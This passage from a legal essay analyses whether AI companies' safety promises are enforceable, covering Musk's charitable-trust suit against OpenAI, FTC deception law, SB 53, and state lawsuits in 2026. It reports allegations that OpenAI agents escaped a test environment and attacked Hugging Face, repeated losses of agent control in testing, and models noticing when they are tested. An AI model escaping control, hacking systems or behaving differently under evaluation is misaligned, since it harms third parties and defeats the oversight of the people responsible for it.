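Unlike the other four, the donor can use the law of *charitable trusts*. Money given to a charity for a specific charitable purpose can create such a trust, and the charity then has a legal duty to use the money for that purpose. Elon Musk relied on this rule when he sued OpenAI in 2024.

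Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. Its founding documents said that its technology would benefit the public, that it would seek to open-source that technology, and that nobody would run the organization for private gain. Musk gave about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In September 2017, while the founders were discussing a for-profit arm, he wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman also reassured Musk, but that November he wrote in his private notes that "it was a lie" if they said they were committed and then became a for-profit company three months later.

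OpenAI formed a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and moved nearly all its intellectual property and staff there. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and in 2023 agreed to invest another $10 billion.

Musk first asked for an order to stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused because it was still "a toss-up" whether he had created a charitable trust, as quoted in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), she then considered two questions that matter to any donor when deciding whether the case should go to trial.

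One question was whether a donor can sue at all. Traditionally, only the state's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust, because the public benefits from it. Since 1964, California courts have also allowed suits by people with a "special interest" in the trust. In 2005, for example, a court let a donor who had paid for a professorship in heart surgery sue when the university failed to appoint someone qualified. Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could sue as well, even though his money had reached OpenAI through intermediaries.

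The other question was whether Musk had given the money for a specific purpose. A gift to a hospital for its general purposes does not create a charitable trust, but a gift "to support medical research" does, even if the hospital already does medical research. Musk said he had given the money on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source. OpenAI said he had given it to support its general mission. The judge left this dispute for the trial.

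By then Musk had dropped his claim that the founders had an implied contract and was instead arguing that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself at his expense. He dropped his fraud claims just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). Three claims remained: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal from OpenAI's leadership.

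After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours on 18 May 2026 and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The cut-off dates for the three claims ranged from August 2021 to August 2022, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding that day, as CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reported. The judge confirmed this in a written order two days later.

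The jurors did not decide whether Musk had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. They "didn't make it past the first question on the verdict form", according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that they reached neither the claim against Microsoft nor OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved badly by trying to hire its employees for a rival.

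Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. On 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on these claims, because he could not normally appeal while the rest of the case was unfinished. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary from August 2026 or later, reported that the judge had not granted the request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. His company xAI did appeal in a separate trade-secrets case against OpenAI. In July the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute, including competition claims that the trial had not covered, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*.

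An appeal would be difficult. The judge pointed out that the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact, and said substantial evidence supported the jury's answer, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Appeals courts are usually reluctant to overturn findings of fact. The advisory verdict technically has no standing with a higher court, as law professor Shari Diamond explained in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), but the judge's decision to adopt it does.

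Musk is right that the court never ruled on whether OpenAI broke its promises. OpenAI may have had a duty that Musk can no longer enforce because he sued too late. The time limit matters to people who rely on safety pledges because companies often move away from a pledge in stages. A donor who sues at the first sign of change may not yet be able to prove a breach, but may miss the deadline by waiting until the breach is obvious. Musk said he began to suspect in 2017 that the others were tricking him, but argued that he could not have discovered the full extent of the change until 2023.

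The case also gives little support to lawsuits by people who only read OpenAI's founding announcement. Gonzalez Rogers let Musk sue because he had given money, and her ruling does not bind other judges. A state attorney general can still enforce a charity's duties. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit but reached a separate agreement with OpenAI in 2025. Most AI companies have never been charities, so they have no charitable donors who could sue over a broken pledge.

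### The five claimants

The table gives each person's most promising routes under American law, which varies between states.

| Claimant | Legal route | What the claimant must show | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Contract | The company offered the pledge in return for something the user did, or included it in her terms | The pledge asks nothing of her, and she may have lost little |
| User | Negligence or product liability | The missing safeguard made the model unreasonably dangerous and caused an injury | Proving that Y would have prevented the injury |
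| Business customer | Contract | The contract contains the pledge, and the company broke it | The company's power to revise the term, or a cap on its liability |
| Bystander | Third-party beneficiary | The company and its customer intended to give people like him a right to enforce the pledge | Contracts rarely give outsiders that right |
| Bystander | Negligence | The company owed him a duty of care, and its carelessness caused his injury | Proving the duty, and that the company is responsible for what a stranger did with its model |
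| Employee | Promissory estoppel | The company should have expected her to act on the pledge, and she did | The company may be free to end the pledge with reasonable notice |
| Donor | Charitable trust | She gave money for a specific charitable purpose, and the company used it for something else | Proving that purpose, and suing in time |

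## When a broken safety promise counts as deception

The user, business customer, bystander, employee and donor each needed something more than the pledge, such as a contract or a gift for a specific purpose, but an official who enforces consumer protection law can start from the pledge. A company may not mislead the public about what it sells, even if no law required it to promise anything about safety. A baker is free to use ordinary flour but may not sell the loaf as organic. Similarly, the official has to prove that an AI company led customers to believe it had done a safety test when it hadn't, but not that it owed anyone the test.

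### What the FTC has to show

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Congress did not define "deceptive", so the FTC set out three elements in its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983):

1. *A company says, omits or does something that is likely to mislead people.* The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone fell for it.
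2. *It is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably in the circumstances.* If a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as teenagers, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
3. *The claim or omission is material.* This means that it is likely to affect people's decisions about a product. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and also claims that significantly concern health or safety.

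A statement doesn't have to be legally binding to be deceptive. The FTC has used section 5 most often against broken privacy promises. No general federal law required American websites to publish a privacy policy, but many did anyway, much as AI companies now publish safety frameworks.

The drug company Eli Lilly ran an email service that reminded people to take the antidepressant Prozac, and promised to protect their privacy. In 2001 an employee sent all 669 subscribers a message that showed everyone's email address. The FTC alleged that Lilly's promise was deceptive because it implied that the company had taken suitable precautions, when it had not properly trained or supervised the employee. The alleged deception was this implied claim, not the leak itself. The claim was material because people who take Prozac have an obvious reason to care about their privacy. By the same reasoning, an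 AI company that advertises a safe model without taking suitable precautions could be deceiving customers even before the model hurts anyone.

The FTC has also sued over promises about the future. Toysmart, an online toy shop, told customers that it would never share their information with third parties. When it went out of business in 2000, it offered its customer list for sale, and the FTC sued. Toysmart may well have meant to keep its promise at first, but customers had relied on that promise when they shared their information, and the company was about to break it.

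The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception under section 5. Instead, it typically obtains an order that forbids the company to mislead people again, and can seek a penalty if the company breaks the order. Google accepted such an order in 2011 and paid $22.5 million a year later, after the FTC alleged that it had misled Safari users about tracking.

### Whether the White House commitments fit the test

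On 25 July 2023, four days after seven AI companies announced their commitments at the White House, the law firm Kelley Drye published *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023). Aalok Mehta and Juan Londono later made the same argument more briefly about the 2026 accord. Kelley Drye's version runs as follows:

1. Senior people from each company affirmed the commitments in public, and at least some companies repeated them on their own websites.
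2. Some of the commitments are definite enough to act on now, such as testing for a list of risks and reporting a model's capabilities and limitations to users.
3. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, wherever the company made it. It has already done so over promises to follow voluntary principles.
4. The FTC considers the "net impression" that a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer, so vague wording does not necessarily protect a company.
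5. The FTC can therefore enforce the commitments, and probably will.

The companies spoke in public, but they made the commitments to the government, and section 5 protects consumers. Their statements to customers on their own websites are better evidence. An Anthropic web page, last updated in July 2026, describes how the company is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. The claim to be "meeting" them is a factual one that could be false, but the claim to be "working towards" them is much harder to disprove.

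Kelley Drye was right that a promise to test is definite, since a company that had done no testing would have broken it. But the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any on the market in July 2023, and a company that tested badly could still say it had tested. Kelley Drye itself admitted that words like "developing" and "prioritizing" left wiggle room.

There are precedents for enforcing voluntary principles, but they are narrower than they sound. Most of Kelley Drye's examples concerned Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two former programmes that let American companies import Europeans' personal data if they promised to follow certain privacy principles. The US Department of Commerce kept a list of participants, and many of the FTC's cases were against companies that falsely claimed to be on it. Such claims are easy to disprove, but no one keeps a comparable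 list of companies that have tested their AI models properly. *Eli Lilly* is a closer precedent, because the FTC had to judge whether the company's precautions were good enough. But Lilly settled, and Kelley Drye conceded that most of the FTC's privacy cases end that way, so judges have seldom had to decide whether the FTC interprets such promises correctly.

The net-impression rule probably helps the FTC. Someone who saw executives from seven companies promise safe AI at the White House would reasonably conclude that the companies test their products before release. A qualification in a linked document would not correct that impression. However, if a company says only that it takes safety seriously, it conveys nothing more specific, and the FTC would struggle to prove that it doesn't take safety seriously.

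Kelley Drye did not discuss materiality, which could be the hardest element to prove. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager cares whether it gives dangerous medical advice, but it is less clear that subscribers choose between chatbots based on how well each company tested whether its product would help with biological weapons. The FTC presumes that claims about health and safety are material, though a company could try to rebut that presumption with evidence that customers cared only about price and quality.

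The FTC took more than three years to send the demands for documents described below. Kelley Drye's argument works best for a definite promise that a company repeats to its customers on a subject they care about. Few of the 2023 commitments clearly meet that description.

### Firm and verifiable commitments in Europe

European law has a specific rule for broken codes of conduct. Article 6(2)(b) of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an EU law from 2005, treats breaking a commitment in such a code as misleading if all of these conditions hold:

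- The company agreed to follow the code.
- The commitment is firm and not aspirational.
- It is possible to verify whether the company has kept it.
- The company tells people, in advertising or selling its product, that it follows the code.
- The practice is likely to make an average consumer take a decision, such as buying the product, that she would not otherwise have taken.

The directive thus builds Fuller's distinction between duty and aspiration into a legal test. In December, the signers of the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, a commitment that is firm and easy to verify. A signer that advertised its membership of the accord to European customers but never hired an auditor could be in breach of the directive. The Paris Call's promise of outside testing "where appropriate" is not firm. A company that signs a pledge at a summit but never mentions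 it to customers does not meet the advertising condition, however firm the pledge is.

A company's own safety framework might fall outside the rule. The directive describes a code as an agreement or set of rules for "traders who undertake to be bound", which suggests a code that several companies could join. But another part of Article 6 covers misleading information about the extent of a company's commitments, so an official could probably still challenge a false statement about a framework.

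Since 27 September 2026, the EU has had a much stricter rule for environmental promises. A company that tells consumers it will be carbon neutral by 2035 must have clear and verifiable public commitments, a detailed and realistic plan, and an independent expert who regularly checks its progress. No equivalent rule covers promises to consumers about developing AI safely. Such a rule would stop companies from advertising safety promises that no outsider could check.

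### Puffery and investors

A company accused of deception often replies that its statement was puffery, as the maker of the Carbolic Smoke Ball did. American judges have considered this defence most fully in suits by shareholders. An investor who sues for securities fraud must show, among other things, that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something material to investors. Three of these suits concerned codes of conduct, which resemble AI principles in style.

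In 2016 the agency that runs Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, found serious failures in plans sold by the insurer Cigna and stopped it from enrolling new customers in them. Cigna's share price fell, and investors sued, pointing to its code of ethics, which had stressed integrity and obeying the law. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York called these statements "a textbook example of puffery" and thought no reasonable investor would treat them as an assurance that Cigna was following every rule.

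A federal appeals court in California reached the same result in *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017). Mark Hurd, Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, had publicly promoted its ethical standards, then resigned after an investigation found that he had broken them. The judges called a corporate code of ethics "inherently aspirational". It sets out how people in a company ought to behave and does not imply that they all do. The judges also feared that ruling otherwise would turn almost any misconduct at a company with a code into securities fraud.

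In *In re Signet Jewelers* (2018), a federal judge in New York let the investors' lawsuit proceed. Signet, which owns several jewellery chains, had stated that it based employment decisions solely on merit and had confidential ways to report harassment. Former employees alleged that senior men demanded sex in return for promotion and that the company retaliated against women who complained. The judge held that Signet's statements were not puffery, partly because the company had used them to reassure investors about those accusations. The judge reaffirmed that view after *Singh*, and Signet settled for $240 million in 2020.

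These cases suggest that a statement's wording and occasion matter more than the kind of document it appears in. "We are committed to developing AI responsibly" is close to what Cigna wrote. "We gave this model to outside testers for a month before release" is a factual claim in any document. A harder example comes from City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In September 2026 a researcher left Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson replied that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". On its own that sounds like puffery, because there is no agreed measure of a safeguard's strength. But Anthropic was answering an accusation, as Signet was when it reassured its investors, and it did so shortly before selling shares. Anyone who sued would still need evidence that the safeguards were weak.

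A company faces more legal risk when it first sells shares to the public. Buyers can sue it over a material falsehood in its registration statement, the offering document it files with the government. They usually don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or that they relied on the falsehood. Companies that are already public have a statutory defence for some predictions, but Congress excluded initial offerings from it.

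Anthropic's filing is correspondingly cautious. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported Anthropic's warning that it cannot guarantee that its safeguards are adequate or that it will identify every capability it should restrict. In an earlier draft, Anthropic also admitted that models may notice when someone is testing them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

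The filing also warns that people could sue Anthropic over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A suit over what Anthropic has said about safety is a different risk, but the company's liability for a false statement does not depend on whether it warned investors about such suits.

Warnings like these make it difficult for a shareholder to claim that Anthropic promised safe models. They offer less protection against claims by customers, who are more likely to read the company's website than a 335-page filing. If Anthropic described its safeguards more favorably to customers, an official could compare the two accounts and ask why it told investors that those safeguards might fail.

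### The cases and investigations of 2026

Several officials and nonprofits took action against AI companies in 2026. Their claims are allegations, and no court has yet found that any of these companies deceived the public about safety.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. State consumer protection laws mostly resemble section 5, and Florida's uses nearly the same test for deception. In a press release, the Florida Attorney General accused OpenAI of "falsely assuring users it was safe". The state's *Complaint* gives more detail about the statements it considers false:

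- ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default".
- Safety is core to OpenAI's mission.
- ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing.
- ChatGPT can reliably carry out complex tasks.

The statement about teenagers seems the strongest basis for a claim. OpenAI used it to advertise a product to families, and parents plainly care whether it is true. OpenAI might answer that "by default" refers to the settings on a teenager's account. Florida alleges that the free version had no age check, and that parental controls work only if a family chooses to link its accounts. The statement about OpenAI's mission is much easier to defend as puffery.

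Florida also describes much more specific promises. OpenAI had pledged 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control very capable AI, but according to Florida the team got 1–2%, mostly on old hardware. Florida also alleges that OpenAI rushed out GPT-4o a day before a Google launch, after one week of safety evaluation instead of months, and that employees were dismayed that the company treated its Preparedness Framework as an afterthought. Yet Florida doesn't include the computing pledge or the framework in its list of deceptive statements, and instead uses them as evidence that OpenAI's general assurances were false. This may be sensible, because few ChatGPT users had heard of either, and a promise that customers don't know about can hardly affect what they buy.

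After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July, officials began looking beyond chatbots to how OpenAI tests its models. In August, a coalition of attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI the same month over what the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) called a "complete lack of oversight".

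On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts, bringing the total to nine with Florida. The eight were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, according to the Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026). The states share the claim that OpenAI sold ChatGPT as a safe product even though its design endangered children and other vulnerable people, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis' *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (2026). Several states object in particular that OpenAI presented it as suitable for children under 13, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

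The eight states also allege that OpenAI misled users into thinking it had tested ChatGPT adequately, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. Adequacy is a matter of judgement, so the states will need a standard to measure the testing against, and OpenAI's own framework could provide one. In August, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. That may affect what a court orders OpenAI to do now, but it doesn't change whether earlier advertisements were true.

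Also on 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. It wanted documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A spokesperson confirmed that the demands concerned potential violations of consumer protection law. The FTC has not accused either company of making a particular false statement.

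Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November. The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They argue mainly that developing such dangerous models is unfair, so they don't need to show that the companies lied. They treat some of the companies' statements as true. They cite warnings by Dario Amodei and Elon Musk that AI could destroy civilization, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. So a company that speaks frankly about danger reduces the risk of a deception claim but gives evidence to people who think its conduct is unfair.

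To sue under this law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, from Boston 25 News, reports that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. In 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The nonprofits can therefore probably meet this requirement, but persuading a judge to halt an industry's research will be much harder.

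California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November under the same statute. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict controls and with constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But the state says that about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted roughly two and a half days, and that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

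The assurance about oversight is the statement in these cases that most closely resembles the safety promises in AI companies' frameworks. It describes what OpenAI was doing at the time, so evidence could disprove it. The state only has to show that the statement was likely to deceive the public, not that any customer lost money. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's users don't care how it runs experiments on unreleased models. So far, it has publicly responded that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That response doesn't explain how the assurance could have been true.

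The table gives the legal position of each action. *Public nuisance* is an old legal claim against conduct that harms the health, safety or comfort of a whole community.

| Action | Law invoked | Remedy sought | Answer | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Consumer protection; fraud, negligence, product liability and public nuisance | Up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, damages, and an end to misleading claims. In September Florida also asked for a ban on new models without outside oversight. | OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and wanted rules for the whole industry. | The September request was pending when Hindustan Times reported on it in November. |
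| Eight states | Consumer protection; public nuisance | Penalties, damages, an end to misleading claims, and no self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they share human values | OpenAI said it had built protections for children and would keep improving them. | Separate cases in eight states' courts |
| FTC | Federal consumer protection law | None yet | CBS News reported none. | Investigation without charges |
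| Four nonprofits | Unfair Competition Law, including a claim of public nuisance | An order to stop developing and deploying new models | Meta declined to comment, and the others did not immediately respond. | Newly filed |
| California | Unfair Competition Law; public nuisance | $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, surrender of profits, and orders on monitoring and secure testing | OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident. | No ruling, according to IBTimes UK |

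### What deception law cannot reach

Deception requires a misleading statement, so a company can avoid it by promising less. In 2023 Anthropic committed to define the fourth level of its safety standards by the time it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, although its policy no longer contained the detailed warning signs for the fourth level that it had once promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A customer who read the revised policy would not have found the old promise in it and could hardly say that it had misled her, though Anthropic may still have owed something to people who had relied on the old policy.

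The FTC has put some limits on escaping a promise by changing it. Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course "Hooked on Phonics", promised not to share customers' information, then rented it to marketers and rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. In 2004 the FTC alleged that the company could not apply the new policy to information it had collected under the old one. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from renting the information. By analogy, an AI company might have to keep a safety promise to people who had already bought a year's subscription because of it, though it could still withdraw the promise for later subscribers.

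The law also gives companies a reason to be vague. A lawyer might advise an AI company to delete "we will test each new model for a week" and keep "safety is at the heart of everything we do". The second sentence is probably puffery, so keeping only that one would lower the company's legal risk but tell customers less. Officials can still act against *unfair* practices, whatever the company has said. Under section 5, the FTC has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC may find that harder to prove than a false sentence on a website.

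Enforcement also depends on which cases officials choose to bring. Only the FTC can enforce section 5, and the president appoints its commissioners. Trump left the FTC out when he named agencies that might deal with misuse of AI, yet it sent its demands to OpenAI and Anthropic about two weeks later. State attorneys general make the public less dependent on federal officials, and those who sued in October came from both parties. But all ten states' suits are against OpenAI, so a customer who suspects a similar deception by another company still needs an official to take up the case. Many states let consumers sue, but usually only if they have suffered a loss.

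Bystanders have an even weaker position, because deception law protects people who might act on a false statement. OpenAI's agents took control of some of Hugging Face's systems, but this did not happen because Hugging Face relied on an advertisement for ChatGPT. Florida, California and the other states added public nuisance claims partly because these can protect people who have never used the product.

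Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends to products. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply it to Johnson & Johnson's marketing of opioid painkillers and threw out a $465 million award. But in 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for home interiors while knowing it was dangerous. If judges in San Francisco follow the paint case, OpenAI's public assurances could support California's nuisance claim as well as its deception claim. Bystanders could then benefit from a court order requiring safer testing, but Bonta could settle the case without asking them.

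## How laws and settlements turn company promises into duties

An official who relies on deception law has to show that a company misled people, which is difficult if few customers read the promise. A California statute known as SB 53 is more direct. Since January 2026, it has required the largest AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it, even if no customer has heard of it. The European Union also imposes duties, and lets companies show they are meeting them by signing a voluntary code. OpenAI has accepted further duties in an agreement with California's attorney general, who could otherwise have tried to block its restructuring.

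### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Companies that train such models are "frontier developers". Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

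A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
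- carried out a cyberattack, or an act like murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

The statute's key requirement is that a company comply with its own framework. Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework might have broken a moral promise or misled its customers. Now it also violates the statute, and the state doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the framework.

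However, the law sets few requirements for what the company must promise. The framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessors and protection against theft. A company could satisfy the requirement on outside assessors by committing to an outside assessment before every release, or by writing that it consults outsiders when it sees fit. In Hohfeld's terms, the company has a duty to follow its framework and a power to decide what the framework requires.

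The rules on revision do little to limit that power. A company must review its framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new text and a justification. The public therefore gets an explanation but no advance notice. A company might weaken its framework on 1 June, release a model on 2 June, and explain the change on 1 July. A court could decide that the old text applied until the new one was published, but the statute doesn't settle this.

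SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how a company manages it, and whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Unlike the FTC, the state does not have to show that a statement would affect consumers' decisions about a product.

Under SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its framework, makes a banned statement, or fails to publish a required document or report a serious incident. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty clause does not mention them. They therefore have legal duties with no penalty in SB 53 itself, much like the unenforceable duties that Kramer and Frydrych discussed.

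Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53. Someone who had lost money might argue that breaking SB 53 is an "unlawful" practice under California's Unfair Competition Law. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court allowed a similar argument about a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed customers' right to sue under that law directly. But a successful private plaintiff could get only a court order or their money back, and a bystander who had never paid the company would probably get nothing.

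Safety staff have a clearer claim, because they can sue a company that retaliates against them for reporting a problem. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to their treatment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have treated them the same way anyway. This protection matters for everyone else too, because an employee may be the only person who can tell the attorney general that a company skipped a test.

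Ziosi (2026) defends the general design in *Trust but Verify*. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench the wrong safeguards, while waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and lets government bodies check their claims. This is a sensible way to learn about a new risk, although SB 53 gives the state limited means of checking. The state receives incident reports and summaries of companies' own risk assessments, but the statute gives it no right to inspect a model or a laboratory.

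### The Midas Project's accusations

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes in AI companies' safety policies, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 several times. The first alleged violation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework.

According to Fortune (2026), that framework requires safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. OpenAI admitted that its framework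 was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report it published with the model.

Under SB 53, the attorney general can ask a court to decide what the sentence means, so OpenAI's own reading is not final. The law's good-faith exception covers statements but not failures to follow a framework, so an honest misreading might reduce the penalty but would not clearly excuse OpenAI.

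OpenAI's clarification did nothing wrong if it only explained what the rule had always meant, but if it changed the rule, OpenAI had to publish a modified framework with a justification. A company that can reinterpret a safeguard in the same document that announces a release is close to Luke in Kramer's example, who cancels his duty not to punch Melanie by clenching his fist.

The later accusations concern a second framework, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 and designated as the one SB 53 requires. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In September the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had not published risk tiers under this framework for three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. Tyler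 Johnston, the group's founder, argued that companies may write their own rules but then have to follow them, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian report based on Fortune's.

OpenAI said it complies with the law. It had assessed the models under the older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level.

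OpenAI's text supports the Midas Project on some risks more than others:

- *Cyberattacks.* The missing tier makes little practical difference. Tier 3 describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, which is close to what "Critical" means. A reader can translate one rating into the other.
- *Manipulation.* The complaint asks for too much. OpenAI's framework describes its approach as "exploratory" and sets out no tiers for this risk, and manipulation is not one of the three routes to catastrophe in SB 53.
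- *Loss of control.* The complaint is strongest here. The new framework has three tiers for this risk, and the Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework has no separate category for it. The public therefore has no other rating to consult, a few months after the attack on Hugging Face.

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of each assessment under its framework, including the results, no later than the model's release. This duty is separate from OpenAI's own promises, so it applies even though OpenAI could argue that it never promised to publish a tier. OpenAI says that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", documents the results in a report, and publishes "details" when a model launches. If it assigned Astra a loss-of-control tier and left it out, the summary looks incomplete; if it never assigned one, it would have to explain why doing so was not practicable.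 The attorney general therefore has a reasonable case, though these remain allegations.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers from two nonprofits, called the newer framework a "watered-down version" of the older one. If that is right, OpenAI has put its weaker promises in the document that the state can enforce. The table compares the two frameworks. Its entries for the older framework's commitments on development, outsiders and internal use come from Not For Private Gain.

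| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To set out OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | To meet "baseline legal requirements" in California and the EU |
| Most dangerous models | OpenAI stops further development at the critical level | No matching commitment to stop development |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and on testing safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit" their input |
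| Models in internal use | Covered | Covered "in some cases", for the risk that they get round oversight |
| Loss of control | No separate category, according to the Midas Project | Three tiers, which OpenAI calls partly exploratory |
| Manipulation | Not one of its tracked risks | Covered, but without tiers |

The newer framework is weaker on the points that Not For Private Gain lists, though it covers two risks that the older one does not track separately. OpenAI still promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough.

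OpenAI's wording on internal use may be too narrow even for SB 53, because it seems to cover only models that get round oversight. The statute covers how a company manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, and mentions such models as just one example.

OpenAI describes the division differently in its announcement of the newer document. It says the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, while the new framework applies the relevant parts to specific legal requirements. There are ordinary reasons to separate the two, since California and the EU define the risks differently and a single compliance document is easier for regulators to use. In December 2025, Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one.

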